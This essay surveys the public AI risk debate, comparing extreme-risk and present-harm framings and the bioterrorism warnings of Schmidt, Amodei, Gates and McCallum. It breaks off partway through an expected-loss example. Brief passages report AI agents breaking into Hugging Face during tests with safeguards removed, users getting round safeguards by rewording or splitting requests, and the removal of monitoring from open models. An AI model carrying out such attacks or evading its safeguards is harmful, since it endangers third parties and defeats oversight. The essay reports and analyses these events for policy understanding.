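# Extreme Risks and Present Harms in the Public Debate about AI, and Why Leading Figures Warn of Hostile States and Terrorists

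## Two kinds of warning about AI

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) come in two main kinds. Some speakers warn of rare events that could kill very many people, such as a biological attack prepared with the help of an AI system. Others warn of harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and false information. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, drew this contrast in February 2025. He said in the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'* that his real fears "are not the ones that most people talk about", and spoke instead of "extreme risk". His examples were a biological weapon in the hands of North Korea, Iran or Russia and an attack by a terrorist like Osama bin Laden.

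Speakers who use the extreme-risk framing describe AI's dangers mainly as unlikely events with very large death tolls or damage, while those who use the near-term-harm framing focus mainly on harms already under way, such as bias, job loss and misinformation. A speaker who emphasizes one kind of danger does not necessarily deny the other.

Extreme risks can have quite different causes. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause mass death or very large damage. The word "misuse" alone covers any deliberate harmful use, down to cloning a voice for telephone fraud. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, whatever the cause. An attack that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

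Both state and non-state actors could misuse AI. A state actor is a government or a group working for one. A non-state actor is a terrorist group, criminal gang or individual acting independently of any government. AI might help the two in different ways and by different amounts, because a government can usually already pay for laboratories and trained staff, while a lone attacker usually cannot.

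That help is called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to measure it: researchers give one group an AI model and another only a baseline such as the internet, then compare how well each does the same task. A related idea, marginal risk, is the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, books and other tools. Safeguards are measures developers take to make a model refuse, detect or block dangerous use, but the report notes that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

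### When a harm comes and how large it is

People often describe the disagreement as one between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these terms conflate four separate choices about what to study: present AI systems or much more advanced ones, immediate effects on society or distant ones, well-understood problems or speculative ones, and harms of every size or only the largest. Writers switch between these choices, sometimes within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by time, as those that society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise when AI is far more advanced.

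Public warnings about AI differ mainly in when the harm would come and how large it would be. Timing and size vary independently, as four examples show.

| | Happening now, or possible with present systems | Later, or building up over years |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm in each case | A hiring tool that marks down applicants of one sex or race | Slow erosion of journalism as AI-written text displaces reporting |
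| Very large harm in one event | A large AI-aided cyberattack on hospitals or a power grid | An engineered pandemic that AI helped someone to design |

"Near-term" usually brings to mind the hiring tool, and "long-term" the pandemic, so the cyberattack and the decline of journalism drop out of the discussion. Yet a large cyberattack would not require far-future technology, since criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use AI in their operations, as Bengio and colleagues report. The decline of journalism could do a great deal of damage in total without ever causing a single day of disaster. Even the pandemic is harder to classify as long-term than it once was. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

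People who confuse the two scales can end up answering claims that their opponents did not make. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni relied on survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. But Bostrom had not assumed that they would come soon, as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply, so evidence about timing did not answer his claim about the size of the risk. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, the real disagreement was over how important and practicable it is to work on the problem today.

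A harm can also change its place in the table. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that present problems affect how vulnerable society will be to later dangers, and that surveillance, job automation and military uses of AI are likely to become more disruptive as the technology improves. Prunkl and Whittlestone similarly ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality. Neither work measures how strong these links are, but both show that a person may care about present harms partly because of their effects on the distant future.

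### The quarrel of 2023 and its spread

The two framings came into open conflict in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who later chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 31,000.

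The letter was less one-sided than its reputation suggests. Two of its four questions concerned propaganda and the automation of jobs, and the other two concerned nonhuman minds that might replace humanity and the loss of control of civilisation. It cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The signatories asked for legal liability for harm caused by AI and for watermarks to distinguish real material from synthetic. But the demand that made the news was a pause on training stronger systems, which would have left every product already on the market unchanged. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied on 31 March, in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), that the harms were already "real and present".

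Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, also signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leaders from Meta signed. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), there was a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks, but people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones, and the statement was kept short to make that easier.

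The one-sentence statement also does not specify how AI might cause extinction, so a person worried about terrorists and a person worried about disobedient machines could both sign it. Present harms appear only in the accompanying text, where the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address them. There the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed "malicious use" among the *immediate* risks, next to misinformation, and contrasted them with a future threat to human existence. Less than two years later, Schmidt placed malicious use by states and terrorists among the extreme risks. Both placements are defensible, because misuse spans the whole table above. But neither the open letter nor the one-sentence statement mentions hostile states or terrorists, and the 2023 debate was chiefly between people worried about loss of control and extinction and people worried about harms already being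 done.

Campaigners tried to join the two concerns. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter on AI licensing, with a title about addressing both present harms and emerging threats. The institute had more success with a narrower demand in September 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. That statement gathered more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter. Because supporters choose to sign, signature counts are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but they do show that the campaign had grown.

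By September 2026 the argument was ordinary news. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) described how Amodei, Altman and Musk had warned of grave danger within days of one another and called for slower development. A safety researcher had just resigned publicly. AI companies had also disclosed that their systems had carried out cyberattacks on their own. In the best-known attack, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. These incidents happened in tests for which the developers had intentionally removed safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often products would behave this way in normal use. They are better evidence that such behaviour is possible, which many people in 2023 still regarded as science fiction.

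The analysts who spoke to ABC News all accepted that AI could do substantial harm, but they disagreed sharply about whether it might kill millions of people. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, took the possibility seriously but stressed how uncertain it was whether AI could keep improving itself. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the media attention to existential risk was "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening". The likelihood of a risk and the attention it deserves are separate questions, because an unlikely risk can still deserve more attention than it gets if the loss would be large enough.

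### Three groups of risk

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task) by how the harm comes about, rather than by when it might happen or how large it might be, and divides them into three groups.

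In malicious use, someone uses AI to cause harm deliberately. The harms range from fraud and faked sexual images, through manipulation and cyberattacks, to biological and chemical weapons. In a malfunction, the system fails to work as its developer or user intended. It may invent a fact or, in the most extreme case, escape human control. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and the economy, and can arise without anyone intending harm or any system failing. Bengio and colleagues discuss two of these risks, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

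Every group therefore includes harms that are already happening and harms that may never happen, and the evidence for the two differs greatly in kind. Under malicious use, 2.2% of more than 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. No comparable count exists for AI-aided biological attacks, where the concern is based on what models can explain and on tests that failed to rule out danger. Under systemic risks, early studies found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists disagree about whether much larger job losses will follow.

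In the same work, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more strictly than in everyday usage, reserving it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The later attack on Hugging Face counts as loss of control in the broad sense because the developer did not intend the harm, but it would meet the stricter definition only if people could not readily bring the agents back under control. People who disagree about whether AI has already "got out of control" may therefore accept the same facts and differ only in how they define the phrase.

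These groups are useful common ground, though not entirely neutral. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues say they leave those subjects to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel. As a result, the biased hiring tool, for many people the standard example of AI harm, has no section of its own in the best-known international survey of AI risk.

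### Why "AI safety" and "AI ethics" became names for two camps

Researchers now commonly use "AI safety" to refer to work on catastrophic risks from future systems, and "AI ethics" to refer to work on discrimination, privacy, labour and the distribution of power. These meanings are narrower than those in ordinary English, where protecting people from a biased hiring tool is also a matter of safety and preventing an engineered pandemic is also a matter of ethics.

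In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine how the meaning of "AI safety" narrowed. They start by defining it as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many people in the field would probably agree with this definition, yet they often talk and act as though safety meant only preventing catastrophe, and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Researchers on those topics have formed their own community, known as fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

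The division predates the letters of 2023. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone described hostility between two groups, with one side dismissing long-term concerns as overblown and a distraction, and some on the other side replying that long-term problems dwarfed all near-term ones. The groups differ partly because they began with different questions. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers treat the task of making AI serve human purposes as "a problem of control", while ethics researchers treat it as "a problem of justice". People who ask how to keep a powerful system obedient tend to study the system itself, while those who ask who benefits from it and who is harmed tend to study the company that sells it.

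The work of safety and ethics researchers overlaps more than those labels suggest. Safety researchers study interpretability, which means working out how a model arrives at its output, and ethics researchers demand transparency. Both do so because outsiders, and often the developers, cannot see why a model does what it does. The groups stay apart largely for institutional reasons. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe, the boundaries of a discipline influence what its members read, whom they work with and which of them politicians treat as experts. These boundaries tend to last because each group trains its successors within them.

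Warnings about hostile states and terrorists fit awkwardly into this division. They usually count as AI safety because the possible death toll is so large. But when Dario Amodei and colleagues set out an early technical agenda for the field in 2016, they defined its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. That definition does not cover a system that works as designed and gives a terrorist the answer he asked for. Preventing such misuse depends as much on police, intelligence services and the makers of laboratory supplies as on AI researchers.

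Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the word "safety" to cover both social and catastrophic harms, and they want each proposal judged on its merits. A shared name would probably help the two groups get a hearing from the same people. A government with a limited budget would still have to decide how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against a smaller harm that is certain.

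## What leading figures say about hostile states and terrorists, and the reasons they give

Four well-known people have warned that AI could help someone carry out a mass attack: Eric Schmidt, Dario Amodei, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, and Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security agency. All four fear biological weapons, but they differ over who would use them, how near the danger is, and what governments should do.

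### The four warnings

Schmidt spoke to the BBC in February 2025 from Paris, where an international AI summit had just ended with the United States and Britain refusing to sign the agreement. He thought that the three hostile states he named could adopt AI quickly enough to "misuse it and do real harm". The terrorist in his "Bin Laden scenario" takes over some part of modern life and uses it against innocent people, much as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used passenger planes. It is clear from the comparison what sort of attacker Schmidt has in mind, but not what an AI system would add to that attacker's abilities.

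Schmidt wanted governments to watch the private companies that will build most AI, without regulating them so heavily that they stop innovating, which he thought was happening in Europe. He also supported American export controls on the chips that run the most advanced systems. Shortly before leaving office, Joe Biden had restricted exports to all but 18 countries to slow the AI research of America's adversaries. Such controls make it harder for a hostile government to train its own models, but they do little to stop a terrorist from using a model that someone else has trained.

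In January 2026, Amodei gave a much fuller account of the danger in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay is about "powerful AI", his term for systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He thinks such systems could be one or two years away but may take considerably longer. He discusses terrorists under "misuse for destruction", one of five groups of risk. In that group he worries most about biology, because a biological attack could kill millions and is hard to defend against. AI has already carried out large-scale cyberattacks, including for state espionage, but he gives them less space because they are much less likely to kill people and he has more hope that defenders can keep up.

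Gates has changed his position more than the others. In July 2023 he wrote that the risks of AI were "real but manageable" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). According to Mint's *Bill Gates raises alarm over AI misuse*, his annual letter for 2026 described the possibility of a non-government group using open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon as a new danger, greater than a natural pandemic. On 27 September that year he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". Two days later, he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that AI could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions. He said that designing a pathogen worse than smallpox had once taken the resources of a nation state, but that small groups could now do it.

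His main remedy is a federal law requiring developers to build monitoring and safeguards into their models. He told NBC that a kill switch would not be enough, because the authorities also need a record of what people are doing with a model. International Business Times Australia's *Bill Gates Warns Rogue Actors With AI Could Drive a Billion Deaths* adds that he did not want to freeze development and thought the rules would hardly slow it. In December he wrote to the incoming Congress with seven proposals. Asianet Newsable's *Bill Gates Urges US Congress to Prioritize AI Action and Safety* reports that they include having developers share safety evaluations with the government before releasing advanced models, and creating an early-warning system for cyber and biological attacks.

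In his annual speech on threats to Britain, on 13 October 2026, McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, and that drones with AI were adding to the problem. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes his view that biological weapons were "not yet realised" but were the form of misuse to which he would "attach greatest weight". He said AI might change that threat by passing dangerous knowledge to people with little skill, or by generating pathogens that nobody has seen before. He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which works with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre.

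| Speaker, date and setting | Attackers named | Weapon feared | Remedy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, February 2025, BBC interview | North Korea, Iran, Russia; a terrorist like Osama bin Laden | Biological weapons | Government oversight without over-regulation; export controls on chips |
| Amodei, January 2026, essay | Disturbed loners and ideological terrorists; separately, governments or companies seeking power | Biological weapons above all | Safeguards in models; transparency laws, then narrower rules; better defences against disease |
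| Gates, September 2026, NBC and *New York Times* interviews | Bioterrorists, small groups, hostile states | Biological weapons and crippling cyberattacks | Federal law requiring safeguards, monitoring and records of use |
| McCallum, October 2026, annual MI5 speech | Terrorists with little skill; Russia and Iran as wider threats | Existing or new biological weapons | A new centre to assess AI threats; guardrails that work; public resilience |

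Gates and McCallum, who spoke within weeks of each other, could both be right about whether the danger exists yet, because Gates was speaking of what AI can do and McCallum of what terrorists have done with it so far. Gates has not been quite consistent about when AI crossed the threshold. In mid-September he said in NPR's *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026) that it was doing so "right now", but two weeks later he told Klein that it had done so early in the year.

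He also has better evidence for his claim about cyberattacks than for his claim about biology. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, for cyberattacks, he pointed to models that had found security flaws in code that people had been checking for more than 20 years. Other experts can verify a result like that. For biology, he relied on his judgement that small groups can now do what only states could do before, which nobody can safely test directly.

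### The argument from motive and ability

Of the four, Amodei gives the most complete reason for thinking that AI would change the threat from terrorists. He takes the starting point from Bill Joy, a computer scientist who warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would give extreme individuals powers once confined to states. The argument has five steps:

1. To kill very many people, someone must both want to do it and be able to do it.
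2. Few people have had the ability, because making and releasing a biological weapon takes long training and a good deal of discipline.
3. Those few seldom want to. Someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career, a stable life and a lot to lose.
4. A capable AI model could supply the missing ability to a person who has only the wish.
5. Among millions of users some will have the wish, and sooner or later one of them will act on it.

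The third step is important but easy to overlook. If motive and ability were unrelated, a few people would have both by chance. Amodei suggests that the two may be negatively correlated, meaning that people who have one are less likely to have the other, and that this has protected the world better than chance alone would.

Suppose that one person in a million would like to cause a mass killing and that one in 100,000 could make a biological weapon. In a world of eight billion people, 8,000 would have the motive and 80,000 would have the ability. If the two were independent, the expected number of people with both would be 8 billion × 1/1,000,000 × 1/100,000, or 0.08, and it would be lower if they were negatively correlated. If AI then gave the ability to everyone with the motive, the number with both would rise to 8,000. The increase would come entirely from the spread of ability, without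 anyone becoming more malicious. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to obtain.

Amodei's examples are people who did have both. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. None of them used a disease that spreads from person to person, and Amodei concludes that this was beyond even their abilities. That is plausible for the cult but less convincing for Kaczynski, who posted bombs to people he had chosen and would have had little reason to spread a disease.

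In the question session after his speech, McCallum said that many terrorists, including al-Qaida, have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for about 25 years and have not found them easy to get, LBC reports. These are organised groups with money, patience and an obvious wish to kill, so lack of ability seems to have been a large part of what held them back.

The fourth step depends on what kind of help a model gives. Amodei is less concerned about a model that recites facts than about one that works like technical support, guiding an average person through a long process over weeks or months and helping whenever something goes wrong. Such help would matter because much of laboratory skill is noticing and correcting mistakes. In January 2026 he believed that models were probably close to being able, without safeguards, to guide someone with a science degree in another subject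 through the whole process. The evidence from tests is mixed.

Most of the attacks Amodei describes would be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival, but one would be an existential risk. The molecules of living things have a particular handedness, as gloves do. Scientists warned in 2024 that "mirror" bacteria, built from molecules of the opposite handedness, might resist everything in nature that breaks organisms down. In the worst case, they could spread until they crowded out other life. The scientists thought someone could plausibly create such bacteria within one to a few decades, and Amodei fears that a model far more capable than today's could shorten that time.

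### Objections to the argument

In 2023 sceptics said that a search engine already provided everything a model could. Amodei answers that Google never had all the necessary know-how, and that by the end of that year models were supplying some of what it lacked. Sceptics then said that models offered theory but did not help anyone get a weapon. He responds by citing Anthropic's tests from mid-2025, which suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. A company's tests of its own product are weaker evidence than an independent trial, though these results led Anthropic to adopt costly precautions.

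Screening DNA orders could also stop an attacker who has already consulted a chatbot. Some companies make DNA to order, and no federal rule requires them to check whether an order includes part of a dangerous pathogen. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He would make screening compulsory, but in addition to safeguards on AI, not in place of them. If nearly every supplier would fill such an order, as the study suggests, a screening law might reduce the danger a good deal whatever happens to AI, though Amodei does not draw this conclusion.

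Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could carry out an attack may still not do so. Many violent loners are impulsive, and months of careful laboratory work would not suit them. A disease might also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and lacks the military look that attracts some killers. Most of the 8,000 people with the motive in the invented example would therefore never begin, or would soon give up.

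Amodei accepts much of this, and would even bet against an attack coming as soon as it became widely possible. But he calls the reluctance of attackers a flimsy protection, because motives can change and some terrorists, like the 9/11 hijackers, put a great deal of time and effort into their plans. He adds that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". That is true, but the danger is urgent only if it would materialize every few years. Once in several centuries would leave time for other defences. The argument shows that AI could raise the risk, but nobody knows how often someone would go through with such a plan, so nobody can say by how much.

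### Why states and terrorists are different problems

Schmidt mentioned hostile governments and a new bin Laden in the same interview, and Gates also speaks of both. But hostile governments and terrorists lack different things, and different things can restrain them.

A government can already pay for scientists and laboratories, so AI might at most save it time or help it design something new. For a terrorist group or a lone attacker, the same help could make an attack possible. Gates's remark about pathogens that once needed a nation state depends on this view, since it describes small groups catching up with governments.

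Governments are also easier to deter. Other countries can threaten to retaliate against their territory, armies and leaders, and an epidemic they release abroad may spread back to their own people. Someone who expects to die in an attack has little reason to fear punishment, and a small group may have no territory to strike. Still, Amodei's account of the best objection suggests that the risk of catching the disease might put off some unskilled attackers.

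In his speech, McCallum talked about "low sophistication actors" when he explained the danger of biological weapons, but mainly about sabotage, hired criminals and attempts to divide British society when he discussed Russia and Iran. According to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, MI5's caseload of threats from states has quadrupled in a decade. Police had made more than 50 arrests in operations linked to Iran in the previous 12 months. These figures are good evidence that hostile states are active in Britain, but not that they are preparing biological attacks with AI, and McCallum did not claim otherwise.

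His account does show why the distinction can break down. He said Russia pays criminals or exploits naive volunteers because its own agents are weaker abroad than they were. A government that works through such people can deny responsibility, and deterrence fails if nobody knows whom to punish. AI could make this worse. As long as only states can engineer a new pathogen, there are few suspects in an engineered outbreak. If small groups can do it too, investigators will have far more trouble deciding whether a government was responsible.

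Governments that distrust each other still share an interest in stopping terrorists. Amodei is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but he sees a chance of it here because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Gates made the same point about China when NBC asked him whether safeguards would put America at a disadvantage. International Business Times UK's *Bill Gates Warns 'Many Jobs Will Disappear, Some Permanently'* (2026) reports that his December letter called for cooperation with China on bioterrorism and cyberattacks in particular.

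Amodei's greater worry about governments is that a state or a company could use AI to seize lasting power. He says this risk probably deserves substantially more concern than terrorism. This argument is separate from the one about biological weapons, because repression on that scale does not require them.

### Deterrence for rivals, denial for terrorists

A month after his BBC interview, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their plan treats the threats from hostile states and terrorists separately. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

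Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rival powers deter one another. If one country tried to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the others, its rivals would have strong reason to sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes relations between the great powers.

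The main doubt is whether rivals would know when to act. Progress in AI is more gradual than a missile launch and harder to see, since much of it happens inside companies. A government might therefore strike too early, start a war over the wrong project, or notice the dangerous one too late. Part of the strategy's answer is that big AI projects are hard to hide, because they need enormous data centres and many staff whom foreign agencies can spy on. Under the strategy, governments would also make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and eventually allow inspections. These measures would reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, but they would help less if the decisive advance were a better method that ran on computers nobody was watching.

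This kind of deterrence also does not cover the case Schmidt raised on the BBC. It is meant to stop a great power from winning a race to superintelligence. A smaller state that used an existing model to make a pathogen would not be in that race, and other governments would have to deter it as they now deter any state from using biological weapons.

Against terrorists, the three authors rely on denial, which means keeping dangerous AI out of their hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear material. They divide this into three tasks. *Compute security* means knowing where advanced AI chips are and preventing smugglers from diverting them. *Information security* means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *AI security* means building those safeguards into the model and the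 service around it.

Open models are the obvious difficulty, because anyone can get the published weights without stealing them. Gates told Klein that anyone can take such a model and switch off its monitoring. According to Constantin, Gates proposes that open models remain free and adaptable but run only on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place. That might work for future models whose developers cooperate, but it is hard to see how it would work for a model that people have already downloaded to their own machines.

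Safeguards on closed models also have drawbacks. Gates complained that Anthropic had set the filters on its newest models too strictly, so that people asking about cancer were diverted to a weaker model. He also wished it were easier to tell someone designing a drug from someone designing a weapon, according to The Daily Beast's *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction*. The two may ask much the same questions, so a filter strict enough to stop the weapon designer will sometimes stop the drug designer too.

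Besides training its models to refuse, Anthropic runs a separate program, called a classifier, that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Amodei says this accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. No law requires such a classifier, so a competitor can save money by not running one. Amodei therefore thinks voluntary action will not be enough. He would start with laws that make companies disclose what they know about risks, and he believes the time for specific rules on biological weapons may be close.

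Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took the opposite view in an NBC interview in the same month as Gates's. According to International Business Times Australia, he argued that each laboratory should take the time it needs when it finds a problem, and that companies have good commercial reasons to be careful because people will not adopt products they do not trust. That reasoning works best when a faulty product hurts the customer who bought it, but in a biological attack the customer is the attacker, and the victims may never have used the product.

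Amodei also wants better defences against disease itself, such as early detection, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine development. He does not expect too much of them, because a contagious disease spreads on its own, while detection and vaccination have to reach many people quickly.

Concern about terrorists using AI predates all of these statements. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in 2023 by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, has a chapter on malicious use that also begins with Aum Shinrikyo. The chapter covers bioterrorism, propaganda, AI agents deliberately released to cause harm, and governments that use AI to entrench their power. Its proposals include limiting access to models with dangerous biological abilities and making developers legally liable. It is mostly about what later models might do, whereas Gates in 2026 was talking about products already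 on sale.

### Other reasons for the emphasis

The argument about motive and ability explains why AI might help terrorists, but it does not fully explain why these speakers stress terrorists and hostile states when there are other large dangers. They give some further reasons, and their careers suggest others.

One advantage of the misuse argument is that people who doubt that an AI system could develop hostile goals can still accept that terrorists have them. Amodei opens his discussion by supposing that AI does exactly what people tell it to do, which is still dangerous because some people will tell it to do terrible things. He does not say that this advantage is why he stresses misuse, and he also treats AI's own behaviour as a serious risk.

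Gates gives timing as his reason for warning about misuse. He regards it as the "imminent risk" and the loss of human control as a longer-term one, Osmonbekov reports. When NBC asked whether AI was already beyond control, he said no, because people could still turn the computers off. He did not dismiss the longer-term danger, and he rejected President Trump's description of talk about extinction as a hoax. McCallum likewise said that the possibility of an actor cleverer than humans was "genuinely novel" and that MI5 was giving it serious attention.

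Governments also have institutions for dealing with human enemies. MI5 could set up its new centre within an existing agency and draw on other bodies that already track criminals and hackers. Amodei cites the treaties against biological weapons as a precedent for agreement between adversaries. Governments have no comparable experience with an AI system that resists control. Gates warns against taking much comfort from these institutions. He told NPR that the US government has many people who understand nuclear weapons and rockets because it helped to develop them, but that private companies developed AI and left the government "playing catch-up".

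Gates himself links his warning to his earlier work on pandemics. In a 2015 talk he warned that the world was not ready for a fast-spreading disease, and after COVID-19 he wrote a book on preventing the next pandemic. Mint reports that in his annual letter for 2026 he recalled the talk, said that heeding it would have greatly reduced the suffering, and then turned to the risk of an engineered disease. His record gives him some authority on how badly governments prepare for epidemics, but less on how much a language model helps someone trying to start one.

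Schmidt chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and defence and which reported in 2021. His years of considering how rival states might use AI may well have led him to think first of North Korea, Iran and Russia, but this is an inference, not a reason he gave the BBC. McCallum's emphasis follows from his job, since MI5 exists to stop people who mean harm to Britain. Amodei and Schmidt also have business interests in AI, which critics have emphasised.

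### The same speakers on jobs and children

All four also discuss harms other than extreme risks. In his BBC interview, Schmidt called the situation of children online "particularly disturbing". He supported keeping phones out of schools and banning social media for under-16s, and accepted some responsibility for not having foreseen how the technology would turn out. But he was criticizing phones and social media there, and his fears about AI were about weapons.

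Amodei lists economic disruption among his five groups of risk. He writes that even a perfectly peaceful AI might cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth. McCallum asked his audience to think about toxic posts on social media and what algorithms were showing teenagers in their bedrooms, and he treated both as matters of national security.

In his August 2026 essay, Gates writes more about present harms than about terrorism. Exame's *'Muitos empregos vão desaparecer'* (2026) summarises its three main risks as permanent job losses, the new power of criminals and damage to children's development. The criminals he describes commit fraud, spread false information and make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). But his reasoning is close to Amodei's on bioterrorism, since he argues that AI will let even people with very limited skills attack victims on any scale. He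 thinks office jobs such as customer support and paralegal work will be among the first to disappear, and worries that AI companions which only please children may stunt their development. In December he told Congress that the effect on employment was still small, but that it would be too late to prepare once it had grown much larger.

In September, Gates named five concerns about AI to NPR and called all of them significant: biosecurity, cybersecurity, jobs, people's emotional dependence on AI, and control. Two weeks later, the headlines were about a billion deaths. He gave that figure in reply to an interviewer who had asked whether AI was powerful enough to end all of humanity, and he said that killing everyone would be "pretty hard".

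## The argument for putting rare but very large harms first

Economists can already measure some of the jobs lost to AI, whereas nobody has yet carried out the biological attack that Gates and Amodei fear. People who still put the attack first usually reason from expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% yearly chance of an event that kills a million people has an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year, the same as a harm certain to kill 10,000 people every year.

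Expected loss alone does not tell a government where to spend its money. A volcanic supereruption could kill a large part of humanity, but nobody knows how to prevent one, so money spent on prevention would save hardly anyone. A better guide is the loss that a measure averts for what it costs:

value of a measure = (p₀ − p₁) × L / cost

Here p₀ is the yearly probability of the event without the measure, p₁ is the probability with it, and L is the loss if the event happens. Some measures, such as stockpiling vaccines, reduce L instead. The first money spent on a neglected problem usually does the most good, because the cheap and effective steps are still available. Anyone who wants to put extreme risks first therefore has to show both that the risks are large and that affordable measures would reduce them.

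### A worked example

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if large language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but the institute's tests suggested that one already on the market had done so.

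The experts' median estimate fell to 0.4% when they assumed both that developers would keep such models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricks that get round safeguards), and that suppliers of synthetic DNA would have to screen their orders.

To turn these percentages into expected deaths, one needs a figure for the size of the epidemic. The study sets only a minimum of 100,000 deaths, so suppose that the average would be one million:

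- baseline: 0.3% × 1,000,000 = 3,000 expected deaths a year
- with highly capable models: 1.5% × 1,000,000 = 15,000
- with those models and both remedies: 0.4% × 1,000,000 = 4,000

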